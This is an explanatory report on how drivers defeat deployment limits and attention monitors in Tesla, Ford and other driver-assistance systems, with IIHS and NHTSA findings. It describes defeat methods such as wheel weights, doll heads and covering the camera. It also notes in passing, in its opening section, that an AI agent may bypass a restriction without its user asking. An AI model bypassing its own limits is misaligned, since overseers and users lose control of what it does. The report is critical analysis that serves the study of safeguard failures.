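# How users circumvent limits on where, when and how autonomous systems may be used

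## What is a deployment-scope limit, and at which points can it fail?

A deployment-scope limit restricts where, when, by whom, for what purpose or under what supervision a system may operate. Companies that make driver-assistance systems, drones, robotaxis and AI agents seldom release them without such limits. A car maker may allow hands-free steering only on motorways it has mapped, a drone maker may program a maximum altitude into its aircraft, and an AI company may close its service to children or to residents of certain countries. Some users get round these limits, and how they do it depends a good deal on how the limit works.

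### The main kinds of limit

Limits on where a system may be used usually rely on a geofence, a map boundary that software uses to permit, warn about or block operation. SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) includes the example of a driverless truck that may work only by day, inside a geofenced sea port and along set roads to a distribution centre 30 miles away. A region lock is coarser and keeps a feature off in countries, or on vehicles, for which it lacks approval. Other limits cap distance or height, such as how far a drone may fly from its pilot.

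A limit on supervision requires a person to watch the system. Cars enforce it with an attention monitor, which uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is supervising. The nearest equivalent in an AI agent (software that carries out tasks for a user, such as editing files or making purchases) is the permission prompt, which asks for the user's approval before the agent takes an action. Limits on the user depend on age, licence or nationality. Limits on purpose depend on what the user intends to do, which is hard for a machine to check because the same drone flight could be used to film a wedding or plan a burglary.

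One product can have several of these limits at once. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described Ford's BlueCruise in a 2026 report on two fatal crashes. BlueCruise's hands-free mode runs only on "Blue Zone" roads, which are limited-access highways that meet Ford's criteria and for which the car has detailed maps. The mode also has a speed cap of 80 mph, tracks the driver's gaze with a camera, and requires a subscription. A second mode, which requires hands on the wheel, can be used on any type of road at cruise speeds up to 113 mph.

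### Operational design domain and Level 2

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its engineers designed it for, such as roads, weather, speeds, places and times of day. In SAE International's usage, a feature has a single domain, however many variables make it up, and works as designed only when all of its conditions are met. A deployment-scope limit restricts how the system may be used, and it need not match the domain. For example, a maker can leave a feature available on roads it did not design the feature for. The domain also does not always mark the edge of what is safe, because revenue potential and risk management may shape it too, according to a footnote in the SAE standard. Using a system outside a limit is therefore not necessarily dangerous.

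The same standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full automation on any road a typical human driver could manage). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the human driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, it can also bring itself to a safe stop without help. A system's level depends on what its maker designed it to do, not on how people use it. If someone using a Level 2 system falls asleep or fools the attention monitor, the system is still Level 2 and that person still has the role of driver.

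The April 2021 edition is still the one in use. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) call it the prevalent taxonomy today, but they find a gap between how it defines its terms and how car buyers, carmakers and policymakers understand them. The technically equivalent international edition, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is awaiting revision.

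### Enforced limits and written ones

By definition, Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor their own domain and do not operate outside it. Level 2 features don't have to do this, because SAE International leaves the driver to decide when to engage the system. Many Level 2 limits have therefore existed only in the owner's manual. In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, counted only one system, Cadillac's Super Cruise, that used satellite positioning to confine itself to particular highways.

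BlueCruise has both kinds of limit. Ford's software checks the road before it allows hands-free driving, whereas the advice against using hand-held devices at the wheel is in the manual, and nothing in the car specifically detects a phone. The NTSB also found a limit that the software does not enforce and the manual does not specifically mention, so drivers can hardly be expected to observe it. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving, a choice Ford made to avoid false braking.

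*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approval rule for Level 2 systems, moves more of the limits into software. The system may become active only if the driver is in the driver's seat with the belt fastened, the attention monitor is working, and the car has not detected that it is outside the system's boundaries. If the system cannot detect a boundary, the maker must document the gap and justify it to the approval authority. UN delegates endorsed changes to the rule in January 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), including new provisions for hands-off driving on motorways and for overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation.

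The same distinction applies to AI products. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a request or close an account, but one that publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run or alter, must rely mainly on its licence terms after release. A user can break a limit that exists only in writing without having to bypass any technical barrier.

### The five parts of an enforced limit

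An enforced limit has five parts: a rule, a proxy signal, a decision, an enforcing action, and a record of who is entitled to use the system. The steering-torque monitor in Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, has all five. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes how the monitor worked in 2020 Model 3 cars running software from 2021 and 2022.

The rule requires the driver to supervise the car at all times. No sensor can measure supervision, so the car measures a proxy signal that usually accompanies it, in this case torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. Torque is taken as a sign that the driver's hands are on the wheel, which is in turn taken as a sign of attention. The sensor registers torque only when the driver moves the wheel, so an attentive driver whose hands rest too lightly can fail the test. Cameras that track the eyes provide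 a closer proxy for attention, but they too detect only physical signs. UNECE concedes in its regulation that current monitors cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement.

The next step is the decision, in which software compares the signal with a threshold and a timer. Autopilot's timing varied with the driver's behavior and the road. Makers keep the exact logic secret, but Ford's and the UN's numbers are public. In the hands-required mode of Ford's BlueCruise, the first warning comes after 15 seconds without steering input. The UN rule requires a warning after five seconds with hands off the wheel at speeds above 10 km/h, but allows up to five more seconds if the car can confirm that the driver has not looked away.

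If the system decides that the driver is not complying, it takes the enforcing action. Autopilot began with an attention reminder, an alert for the driver to put hands on the wheel or eyes on the road. This was a flashing blue light and a text instruction to apply slight force to the wheel. Autopilot then added one tone, and later two. Finally, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and Autopilot imposed a lockout, a penalty that makes a feature unavailable for a set period or the rest of a trip. The UN minimum is less strict, requiring a lockout no later than the second time that prolonged inattention makes the car begin an emergency stop.

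The record is the part that drivers notice least. After a lockout, the Tesla recorded it and, if the driver tried to re-engage Autopilot, displayed a message that the steering function was unavailable for the rest of the drive. Longer-lived records, called entitlements, are usually stored on the maker's server and list which features a given user or device may use. When Ford's subscription lapses, for example, the driver loses the hands-free mode but keeps cruise control and lane centring.

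A limit can fail at any of the five:

- The rule can permit too much, as when BlueCruise's fixed cap of 80 mph left a car free to cruise at about 71 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.
- The proxy signal can be present without the thing it stands for, as when a weight on the steering wheel supplies torque and no hand is there.
- The decision can rest on a poor threshold, so that a glance at the road lasting a fifth of a second counts as renewed attention.
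- The enforcing action can be too weak or even dangerous: IIHS noted in 2020 that some systems simply switched off after repeated alerts, which would leave an incapacitated driver's car with nobody steering.
- The record can name the wrong person, as when a teenager uses a parent's account.

The two BlueCruise crashes show why the parts need to be diagnosed separately. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed the driver of that car. During the last five seconds, the Ford driver mostly looked at the centre screen, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time, and his three glances ahead added up to at most 0.4 seconds. The camera recorded this, but the software defined distraction as more than five continuous seconds of looking away, and any forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. It therefore rated him attentive with medium to high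 confidence. In Philadelphia a week later, the camera placed the driver's gaze on the windscreen for the full five seconds before impact, but an image from inside the car shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her. A stricter timer might have caught the San Antonio driver, but it would not have helped in Philadelphia because the camera's gaze reading was itself misleading.

Torque monitoring had already shown the same weakness on a larger scale. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, analyzes Autopilot crashes from before a December 2023 recall. In 59 of the 109 frontal collisions with enough data to tell, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for five seconds or more. The agency concluded that drivers had crashed while satisfying Tesla's monitoring criteria. It criticized the rule as well as the signal, because weak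 monitoring was paired with a system that could operate so permissively.

### Mistake, adaptation, defeat and attack

People can end up outside a limit without meaning to. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, the driver appeared to have unknowingly switched off Autopilot's steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of those cases, the crash came less than five seconds later. A tamper-proof sensor would not have helped these drivers, but clearer displays might have.

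Adaptation within the rules is harder to classify. The 14 drivers whom Mueller and colleagues followed for a month learned the pattern of the reminders. As the weeks went on, they responded faster and spent more time on other activities between alerts. A driver who does this gives a genuine signal when the car prompts for one, but still undermines the rule's purpose.

In deliberate defeat, the user disables the safeguard or makes it register something false. The user may give a sensor false input, alter software, send false messages over the CAN bus (the internal network that connects a car's control units) or borrow someone else's entitlement. A defeat device is an object or module whose purpose is to make a safeguard report that its condition is met.

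An outsider can attack a system with the same methods its user would use to get around a limit. GPS spoofing, for example, feeds a receiver false satellite signals or false position data so that it reports the wrong location. A pilot who spoofs his own drone to enter a forbidden zone is circumventing a limit, while a stranger who spoofs that drone is attacking the pilot. Designers need to distinguish the two cases because the owner has unlimited time with the device, and protection against strangers may not slow him down at all.

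Adaptation and defeat differ in the user's intent, which vehicle logs do not record. NTSB inferred that the Philadelphia driver probably held her phone where she did to avoid alerts, but it could not interview her, and it estimated that she was also drunk. It attributed the crash to both overreliance and misuse, which overlap as it defines them. Regulators often prefer the broader category of foreseeable misuse, which means using a system against its instructions in a way the maker could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. This category can include adaptation and some deliberate defeat, and it has legal consequences for the maker. NHTSA found that foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal Autopilot crashes. UNECE lists it separately from unauthorised modification of hardware or software and requires makers to guard against both.

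A system can also exceed its limits without any user circumventing them. For example, a robotaxi may leave its service area because its map is faulty, or an AI agent may bypass a restriction without its user asking it to. These are problems with the system's reliability or its own behaviour.

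## How do drivers fool systems that check their attention?

Car makers have used two main proxy signals to check that a driver is supervising: force on the steering wheel and, more recently, the driver's head and eye position, recorded by a cabin camera. Drivers have faked both. Most of the documented cases concern Tesla. According to the US product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2021), Tesla still relied on wheel force in 2021, when BMW, Ford, GM and Subaru already had camera-based systems.

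### Force without a hand

A torque sensor cannot distinguish a hand from a weight, and a driver with a hand on the wheel may still be reading a phone. Cristovao pointed out in *Tesla adds Driver Monitoring System, DMS to Model 3 and Model Y* that attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel sometimes got prompts too, which Tesla owners call "nags".

Jake Fisher, head of car testing at Consumer Reports, describes in Krisher's *Tesla is allowing no-hands driving with Autopilot for longer periods* how Tesla made its prompts more frequent. In 2015, Autopilot waited about three minutes without torque on the steering wheel before it warned the driver. Tesla later cut the wait to 30 seconds, though the figure kept changing between software updates. A shorter wait leaves less time for inattention, but it also produces more prompts for drivers who are already watching the road, and it does not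 stop drivers who fake the torque signal.

The Autopilot Buddy, a $199 device, simulated the light torque of a human hand on the steering wheel, so the car did not warn drivers who had let go. Its maker advertised it as a "nag reduction device". On 19 June 2018, NHTSA announced that it had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. In its *Consumer Advisory* (2018), the agency described the device's primary function as disabling a safety feature, and it claimed authority over the product because such aftermarket devices are motor vehicle equipment. The company had until 29 June to reply and to certify that it had ended all US marketing, sales and distribution.

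The maker said in its defence that it had designed the device for "closed track use only" and did not intend it as a hands-off device. Car Throttle's *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA* (2018) was somewhat derisive about this, since it is hard to think of a reason to use Autopilot on a race track, let alone to silence its warnings there. NHTSA based its argument on the device's effect, and its advisory did not address the disclaimer.

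The company stopped taking US orders and later listed the product as discontinued. Electrek's 2026 article *Tesla’s self-driving safeguards fooled by $30 doll heads* reports that imitations persisted. Tesla publicly supported NHTSA's action but kept using torque to test whether a driver was present.

### An empty seat on a test track

In April 2021, Consumer Reports engineers got a 2020 Model Y to drive on Autopilot with nobody in the driver's seat. They tested it at under 30 mph on a closed half-mile track, with safety crews standing by. A weight supplied the force on the wheel, and none of the car's other checks required a person in the seat. Over several trips, the car followed the painted lane lines and gave no warning. Fisher concluded that the system "couldn't tell if there was a driver there at all".

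The demonstration went further than the Autopilot Buddy case, because buyers of that device were still supposed to sit behind the wheel. It involved one car and two trained testers, so it proves that the monitor could fail completely but doesn't show how often drivers took advantage. In 2018, though, Car Throttle mentioned a real case, in which a man had recently been banned from driving for moving to the passenger seat of his Model S while Autopilot drove.

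The car already had a weight sensor in the seat, used for the belt warning and the airbags, and a camera above the mirror that could save clips of crashes, but Tesla used neither to check on the driver in real time. About five weeks after the article appeared, an owner posted release notes from a new Model Y stating that the camera could now detect an inattentive driver while Autopilot was engaged. Consumer Reports said this could be a major improvement if confirmed.

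Consumer Reports' later tests were less encouraging. Fisher told Krisher that in 2022 the camera did nothing while Autopilot was on, although it did monitor drivers who used Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which also works on city streets. Teslarati reported that Consumer Reports also criticized Tesla's system for not stopping drivers from using the assistance once they looked away from the road. Some owners complained instead that FSD warned them for merely glancing at the map. Both complaints can be true, because software can warn drivers too readily and still fail to withdraw the assistance from someone who ignores the road.

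In late 2022, social media reports suggested that Tesla's software had begun to detect the devices themselves. *Tesla's EVs May Figure Out If You're Using Devices To Cheat Autopilot* (Loveday, 2022) relayed a claim from Teslascope, a social media account that follows Tesla's software, that cars could now detect a device applying torque and penalise the driver with a "strike". In December, a Twitter user posted a photograph of an in-car message, reproduced in *Elon Getting Smarter*, that read "Hands-on defeat device detected." The user wrote that a friend had received a strike for using a counterweight. These reports don't show how many devices the software missed.

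### A setting that silenced the prompts

The next controversy concerned Tesla's own software. Donaldson (2023), then NHTSA's acting chief counsel, wrote to the company on 26 July 2023 about an Autopilot configuration that let drivers go for extended periods without a prompt to apply torque to the steering wheel. The researcher who discovered it had nicknamed it "Elon mode", according to CleanTechnica (2023). The sensor still worked in this configuration, but the software stopped requiring its signal, so drivers didn't need a device to fake it.

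It is unclear who could turn the setting on. Donaldson wrote that owners might be able to change the configuration themselves, which would be circumvention by users, and he feared that more of them would try now that the public knew about it. CleanTechnica raised the possibility that the setting was on in some owners' cars without their knowledge, which would mean that the maker had relaxed its own limit.

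NHTSA ordered Tesla to state under oath how many consumer cars contained the setting, how many had it active, how to activate it, why Tesla had installed it outside its engineering fleet, and what crashes or near misses had followed. Failing to respond fully could have cost the company up to $26,315 a day. Tesla replied on the deadline, 25 August, and requested confidentiality for the whole response, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Special Order* (2023).

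Fisher suggested a more innocent explanation to Krisher. Tesla might have relaxed the wheel prompts because it had switched on camera monitoring and needed them less. That could explain the newer cars, but older Teslas had no cabin camera.

The setting also makes some of the evidence about cheating devices harder to interpret. Electrek's April 2026 article *Tesla cracks down on FSD hacking devices, remotely shuts down access* alleges that a prominent Tesla promoter was "evidently" using a device to suppress the prompts in his videos. No prompts appear on screen, and he dodged questions about them, but a car with the hidden setting might have looked the same on film.

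### From the wheel to the face

Tesla's December 2023 recall added warnings. In spring 2024, a software update made the cabin camera, rather than steering-wheel torque, the main check on whether drivers were paying attention, as Notebookcheck's *Tesla cabin camera will watch over drivers for road attention* reported. Drivers who kept their eyes on the road then received far fewer wheel prompts. The system still used torque in cars without a cabin camera, when visibility was poor, and when drivers wore sunglasses or low-brimmed hats.

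In May 2024, ArenaEV described a forthcoming Tesla update as a crackdown on a sunglasses loophole. By September, the camera could monitor drivers who wore sunglasses, and the software had begun to check drivers' hands for phones and tablets, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices*. One owner tried to trick it by holding an energy bar, and the car suspended Autopilot. If his account is right, the software was reacting to an object that resembled a phone, which is another proxy for inattention.

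Tesla also changed its written rules. In April 2025, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, still told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. By May 2026, Tesla required US drivers only to remain attentive and ready to take over. It has kept the hands-on rule for the Model S built between 2012 and 2020, probably because those cars lack a cabin camera. The manual for the Netherlands is the most explicit about what the camera looks for. It defines attentiveness as having the eyes on the road and the hands available to take control, and it requires the driver's hands to be empty during hands-free operation.

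Where a driver is looking indicates attention better than torque on the steering wheel does, but a driver can put an object that looks something like a face in front of the camera. If the camera loses its view, the system goes back to the older, weaker test of checking for force on the wheel.

Some unclear images come from honest drivers. Tesla's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning*, which covers a related feature that uses the same camera when FSD is not driving, lists conditions that can impair detection, including a dirty lens, sunrise and sunset, glasses, hats, face masks, extreme seating positions, illness and sight in only one eye. A monitor that required a clear view of both eyes would shut out many people who were watching the road, so Tesla's FSD camera does not need full visibility of the eyes. This probably also means that a decoy can be less convincing and still work.

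Tesla's penalties for inattentive drivers have become more predictable and, in some respects, milder. Tesla at first removed drivers from the FSD test programme indefinitely, then switched to suspensions of about two weeks, as InsideEVs reported. Under the current US rules, it suspends the feature for one week after five "strikeouts", or three in cars without a cabin camera. A driver gets a strikeout after ignoring several warnings and losing the system for the rest of a trip. In September 2025, the company cut the time it takes to clear a strikeout from seven days to 3.5, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025). Covering the camera can also earn a strike, and Tesla keeps charging subscribers while they are suspended, as InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man’s Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* noted.

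Tesla's manual sets a heavier penalty for cheating than for inattention, warning that using devices designed to circumvent the attentiveness check may lead to permanent loss of the feature and a ban on future use. But Tesla has to detect the device first. A driver whose decoy works perfectly never appears inattentive and gets no strikes, so the strike system mostly disciplines drivers who aren't cheating or whose decoys fail.

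### Other makers and open-source software

In 2021, Consumer Reports cited GM's Super Cruise as the better example. It uses an infrared camera to check that the driver is watching the road, and it can slow the car to a stop if the driver ignores repeated warnings. Super Cruise therefore measured attention more directly than Autopilot did at the time, and responded more forcefully to inattention. However, in their demonstration that April, the engineers did not try to fool GM's camera or those of BMW, Ford and Subaru. Kelly Funkhouser, who took part, thought other manufacturers' systems might be open to the same abuse as Tesla's if they did not monitor the driver. A camera can also misjudge whether the driver is watching the road when nobody is trying to fool it, as in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash.

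Driver monitoring is harder to enforce in open-source projects, because users can edit the monitor itself. The best-known project, openpilot from the US company comma.ai, adds Level 2 steering and speed control to existing cars. NHTSA had already sent the company's founder, George Hotz, a cautionary letter about an earlier product when comma.ai added driver monitoring to its software in July 2018 (CleanTechnica, *Comma.ai Adds Driver Monitoring To Its Self-Driving Software Stack*, 2018).

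Comma.ai lets developers change much of openpilot, including the neural networks, interface and tuning, but asks them to leave the driver monitoring alone. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* gives as its first principle that the driver must always be paying attention, which openpilot encouraged with both a camera and a torque-based hands-on-wheel detector. A modified version had to keep at least one of the two, and could drop the other only as long as Tesla also considered one enough. By tying its minimum to Tesla's practice, comma.ai accepted the torque check alone, even though it was easier to fool than the camera.

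The current rules in comma.ai's *Safety* forbid developers to disable or weaken driver monitoring in the versions they publish. If a developer does so, comma.ai bans the developer and that version's users from its servers. A major offshoot, sunnypilot, has adopted the same policy. Under its *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, reducing the monitoring gets the modified version and the device banned from both projects' channels.

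These bans work by cutting off access to comma.ai's servers, because the company cannot control what people install in their own cars. They deter users only as far as users value the services they would lose. Extending the ban to users is sensible because it gives ordinary drivers a reason to avoid a version whose developer has weakened the monitor. Still, comma.ai can only "strongly discourage" people from running versions that lack the safety code, much the same difficulty that the publisher of an open-weight model has.

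### Doll heads and videos of cheating

In June 2026, Wired reported that Chinese Tesla drivers were buying miniature plastic heads to fool the cabin camera. Some of the heads resemble celebrities, including the actor Dwayne Johnson. *Chinese Tesla drivers defeat safety camera with fake $30 plastic heads* (newmobility.news, 2026) repeats Wired's price range of $10 to $40, while Electrek gave $20 to $50. Sellers call the heads "travel companions" or "dashboard decorations", much as the Autopilot Buddy's maker said its product was for closed tracks. But in customer reviews, buyers say they want to look at their phones, eat or sleep while the car drives.

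Tesla's software tracks head position and eye movement, and a forward-facing model head can apparently fool it while the real driver looks elsewhere. Electrek criticised Tesla for using a system that a static object could fool and argued that it should check for a live person. A stricter test could produce more false alarms for real drivers. InsideEVs' *Tesla Owners Are Using Doll Heads To Fool Full Self-Driving* also discusses this trade-off.

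How reliably the doll heads work is unknown. The most detailed account, which Electrek takes from the technology site Digital Trends, describes one Model 3 owner who reportedly drove for 30 minutes without an alert while eating sunflower seeds with one hand and filming with the other. It covers a single drive, with no comparison drive in the same car without the doll head. Sales of defeat devices are better documented because the products were sold openly, but no published source counts the drivers who use doll heads, wheel weights or any other such device.

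A further claim from 2026 is even weaker. It comes from a social media post, covered by Motor1, which said a printed image had defeated Tesla's cabin camera. Commenters replied that a flat picture would not fool Ford's and GM's infrared cameras. They may be right about Ford and GM, but the contrast with Tesla is less clear than they suggested, because Tesla's own manual mentions infrared illuminators that work with the cabin camera.

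By August 2026, some owners were posting videos of themselves fooling the systems that check their attention. Electrek's *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (2026) collected clips from Instagram, TikTok and X. In one, a driver appears to be asleep while the car is moving. In another, a man plays a video game with a controller and boasts in the caption that he "beat the eye tracking camera". A third shows a banknote covering the camera. Electrek also found people selling apps and hardware that defeat a different safeguard, which blocks video on the centre screen while the car is moving.

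The clips are evidence that some owners are willing to be seen doing this. The article describes a flood of them but gives no count, and it relies on the owners' captions for what happened. A driver who appears to be asleep may be acting, and a clip of a few seconds cannot show whether the car intervened a minute later. Drivers whose cars shut the system off also have less reason to post a clip. The banknote clip is especially hard to interpret because Tesla says the car should prompt the driver to apply force to the wheel when the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms.

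Electrek reported that Tesla had been tightening its camera monitoring throughout 2026. In July, *Tesla app code shows cabin camera identity check for FSD* (Jadhav, 2026) described a possible next step, unreleased code that would compare the person in the driver's seat with approved driver profiles. If the face did not match, the car could refuse to start FSD and alert the owner by phone. This would be a considerable change, since Tesla states in its manual that the camera does not currently identify anyone. The check would run before FSD engages, so it might stop a teenager from using a parent's access, but it would not establish that an approved driver was still watching the road an hour later.

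## What do drivers learn to do without any cheating device?

Drivers who never buy a wheel weight or a doll head can still learn how long the car waits before warning them and what stops the warning. Researchers class this as behavioural adaptation, which the OECD defined in 1990 as behaviour that follows a change to roads or vehicles and that the people who made the change did not intend (quoted in Kim, 2026). Two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), each a month long, recorded it on video as volunteers drove borrowed cars.

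### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 12 men and two women, aged 25 to 58, who had never used partial automation. Each participant had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of practice on the road, then used the car as their own for a month. Autopilot still monitored drivers only by steering torque. The researchers used their own cameras to record 1,233 trips with Autopilot, 12,161 miles with the system on, and 3,858 attention reminders.

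The reminders followed the four-phase sequence described earlier: a silent visual message, one tone, two tones, and the slowdown and lockout. When drivers let the sequence run, the silent phase lasted 13 seconds on average and never much more than 15. Three sequences skipped from the first phase to the fourth, but a driver could usually ignore a reminder for several seconds without penalty.

Drivers ended about 98% of Autopilot's reminders in the silent phase, after an average of about three seconds. In two-thirds of all cases they nudged the wheel, occasionally with a knee, and in another 14% they turned a dial on the wheel, which Autopilot also accepted.

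Drivers' behaviour changed quickly over the four weeks. The rates and times below are estimates from the study's statistical models, except in the last two rows, which are direct observations.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent-phase reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a silent-phase reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
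| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 s | 2.81 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Drivers triggered more reminders and let fewer of them escalate. The researchers coded behaviour from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. Around reminders that stayed silent, the share of that time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the last. Glances away from the road and the car's screen rose by nine points, as did time spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

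The reminders got shorter, mostly by the second week. The study's abstract reports that people learned to respond more quickly, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to reach it at the end of the month as at the start. The clearer change is that drivers rarely let a reminder continue for long.

Some of the results suggest that the sensor detects hands poorly. About half of the silent-phase reminders began when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The same was true of eight of the nine lockouts in which the video showed the driver's hands, so a lockout is poor evidence that someone was driving hands-free. It is mostly unknown whether those drivers were watching the road, because the researchers could code gaze in only five of the 16 lockouts. The silent reminders also drew drivers' eyes to the centre screen, where Tesla displayed them. Drivers looked at the road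 77% of the time just before a reminder and 56% of the time during it.

### Three groups in a Volvo

The Autopilot study examined only the seconds around reminders. Its companion, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), measured distraction across whole stretches of motorway driving, with and without assistance. It followed 29 drivers in the Boston area, each of whom had a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required hands on the wheel and checked for them with torque sensors.

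Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, without the researchers asking, so the team split the drivers into three groups. Group A (ten people) drove before either update. Group B (ten) drove after the first, which kept the steering assistance on more continuously. Group C (nine) drove after the second, which gave the hands-on-wheel reminder a red icon and more urgent sounds. The table shows what share of the time each group spent on tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming.

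| Group | Weeks 1–2, unassisted | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, unassisted | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

IIHS's public summary, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), says that all three groups did such things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. For groups A and B, that was true only in the second half of the month. In the first half, they were less distracted with the system on, perhaps because they didn't trust it yet.

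The second-half figures for groups A and B come from very little driving. Group A's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about an hour in those two weeks, and group B used it for about 36 minutes. Only group B's difference from unassisted driving was statistically significant in that period. Group C used the system for nearly eight hours in the second half and 18 in the first, so its high level of distraction is better documented, though the data still come from only nine people.

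Group B's behavior is the most relevant to how monitors fail. Its drivers almost always kept at least one hand on the wheel, as Volvo required. But the share of Pilot Assist time they spent on things like eating and grooming rose from 1% in the first half of the month to 24% in the second, a change the torque sensor could not detect.

Group C's drivers had the firmest reminders and were the most distracted, but the software may not be the reason, because the researchers had also changed their recruitment and training. They required group C's drivers to travel at least 100 miles a week on motorways, and told them about the system's benefits, whereas groups A and B had heard mainly about its limitations. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), calls the result unexpected and suggests that long exposure to roads where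 the system works well may bring on distraction sooner. Group C's drivers took both hands off the wheel for about four seconds at a time, compared with 11 for group A late in the month, so the second update's louder reminder may have shortened hands-free driving without reducing distraction.

Not every study finds this decline in attention. Reagan and colleagues compare their results with those of McDonnell and colleagues, who tested drivers before and after six weeks of practice. After the practice, those drivers had a higher mental workload with the automation than without it, and their workload with the automation fell only on a simple stretch of interstate.

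### Training or deterrence?

IIHS's president, David Harkey, took the Autopilot result as a warning. He said that if drivers are taught that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", they will do exactly that. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, was more positive about the reminders. She called them "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior" but said better safeguards were needed to turn that change into attentive driving.

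Mueller and colleagues conclude that a slowdown followed by a lockout deters excessive misuse. Their evidence is that the rate of escalations fell by 64% and that lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and then one. They may be right, but the evidence is thin. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline in lockouts largely reflects that person's behavior. Three of the four drivers who experienced a lockout tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds on one occasion. The study had no comparison group in cars without a lockout, and all the drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot.

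Harkey's reading explains more of the data. Drivers got more reminders per mile, had their hands on the wheel less and glanced away more, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the reminders had made them more attentive. The main reservation is that the study did not code whole trips. Drivers could have become more attentive between reminders while getting worse around them, though it is hard to see why they would.

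The two readings are compatible, because the consequences of ignoring a reminder differed from those of setting one off. Ignoring a reminder led to noise and eventually a lockout, and drivers largely stopped doing it. They set off reminders more often, which had almost no consequences. On this view, the penalties worked, but Tesla had attached them to the wrong behaviour. Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars could give the stronger warnings sooner when repeated short lapses have already set off reminders during a trip, though nobody in the study drove a car that did this.

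The study did not measure crashes, so it is unknown whether the change made driving more or less safe. Long lapses are riskier than short ones, so replacing a few long ones with many short ones could be an improvement. But IIHS pointed out that short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them does little good. Even a brief lapse can matter if it comes at the wrong moment. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,031 cases in which the assistance disengaged while the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the car came closer to a collision, measured in seconds to impact, in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. A driver who is looking away at the handover has to look up during those five seconds. The dataset covers 364 drivers, far more than either IIHS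 study, but its video shows only the road, so it can't show who had been looking away.

### What owners think of the reminders

The volunteers in both studies were new to these cars. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 604 owners who regularly used such systems, about 200 each for GM's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot.

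Most of the drivers surveyed had received reminders, and most of those had been doing something else at the time. When this last group was asked whether the reminders had changed how often they did such things, 36% of Autopilot users said they now did them less, but 19% said more. Among ProPILOT Assist users, 34% said less and 10% said more. For Super Cruise, the only one of the three systems with a camera in every car surveyed, only 7% said less and 10% said more. The results don't show why a reminder would encourage anyone. Some drivers may have learned to rely on reminders to alert them when needed, which would be reasonable but dangerous.

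Between 2% and 6% of these drivers, depending on the system, said they had done something to stop the reminders so that they could carry on. A few had used objects, such as a water bottle strapped to the wheel. Others had touched the wheel for a moment, much as the volunteers in the Autopilot study did, which may not count as circumventing the monitor.

Only about a fifth of owners who had received reminders were at least somewhat annoyed by them, and 56% to 57% of all owners considered them extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention. Lockouts were less popular: 54% of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users who had experienced one were at least somewhat annoyed. This fits the Autopilot study, in which drivers accepted the mild warning and avoided the severe one. Some owners misunderstood what a lockout was, but the video evidence makes it easier to believe the nine Autopilot users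 who said they had been locked out with their hands on the wheel.

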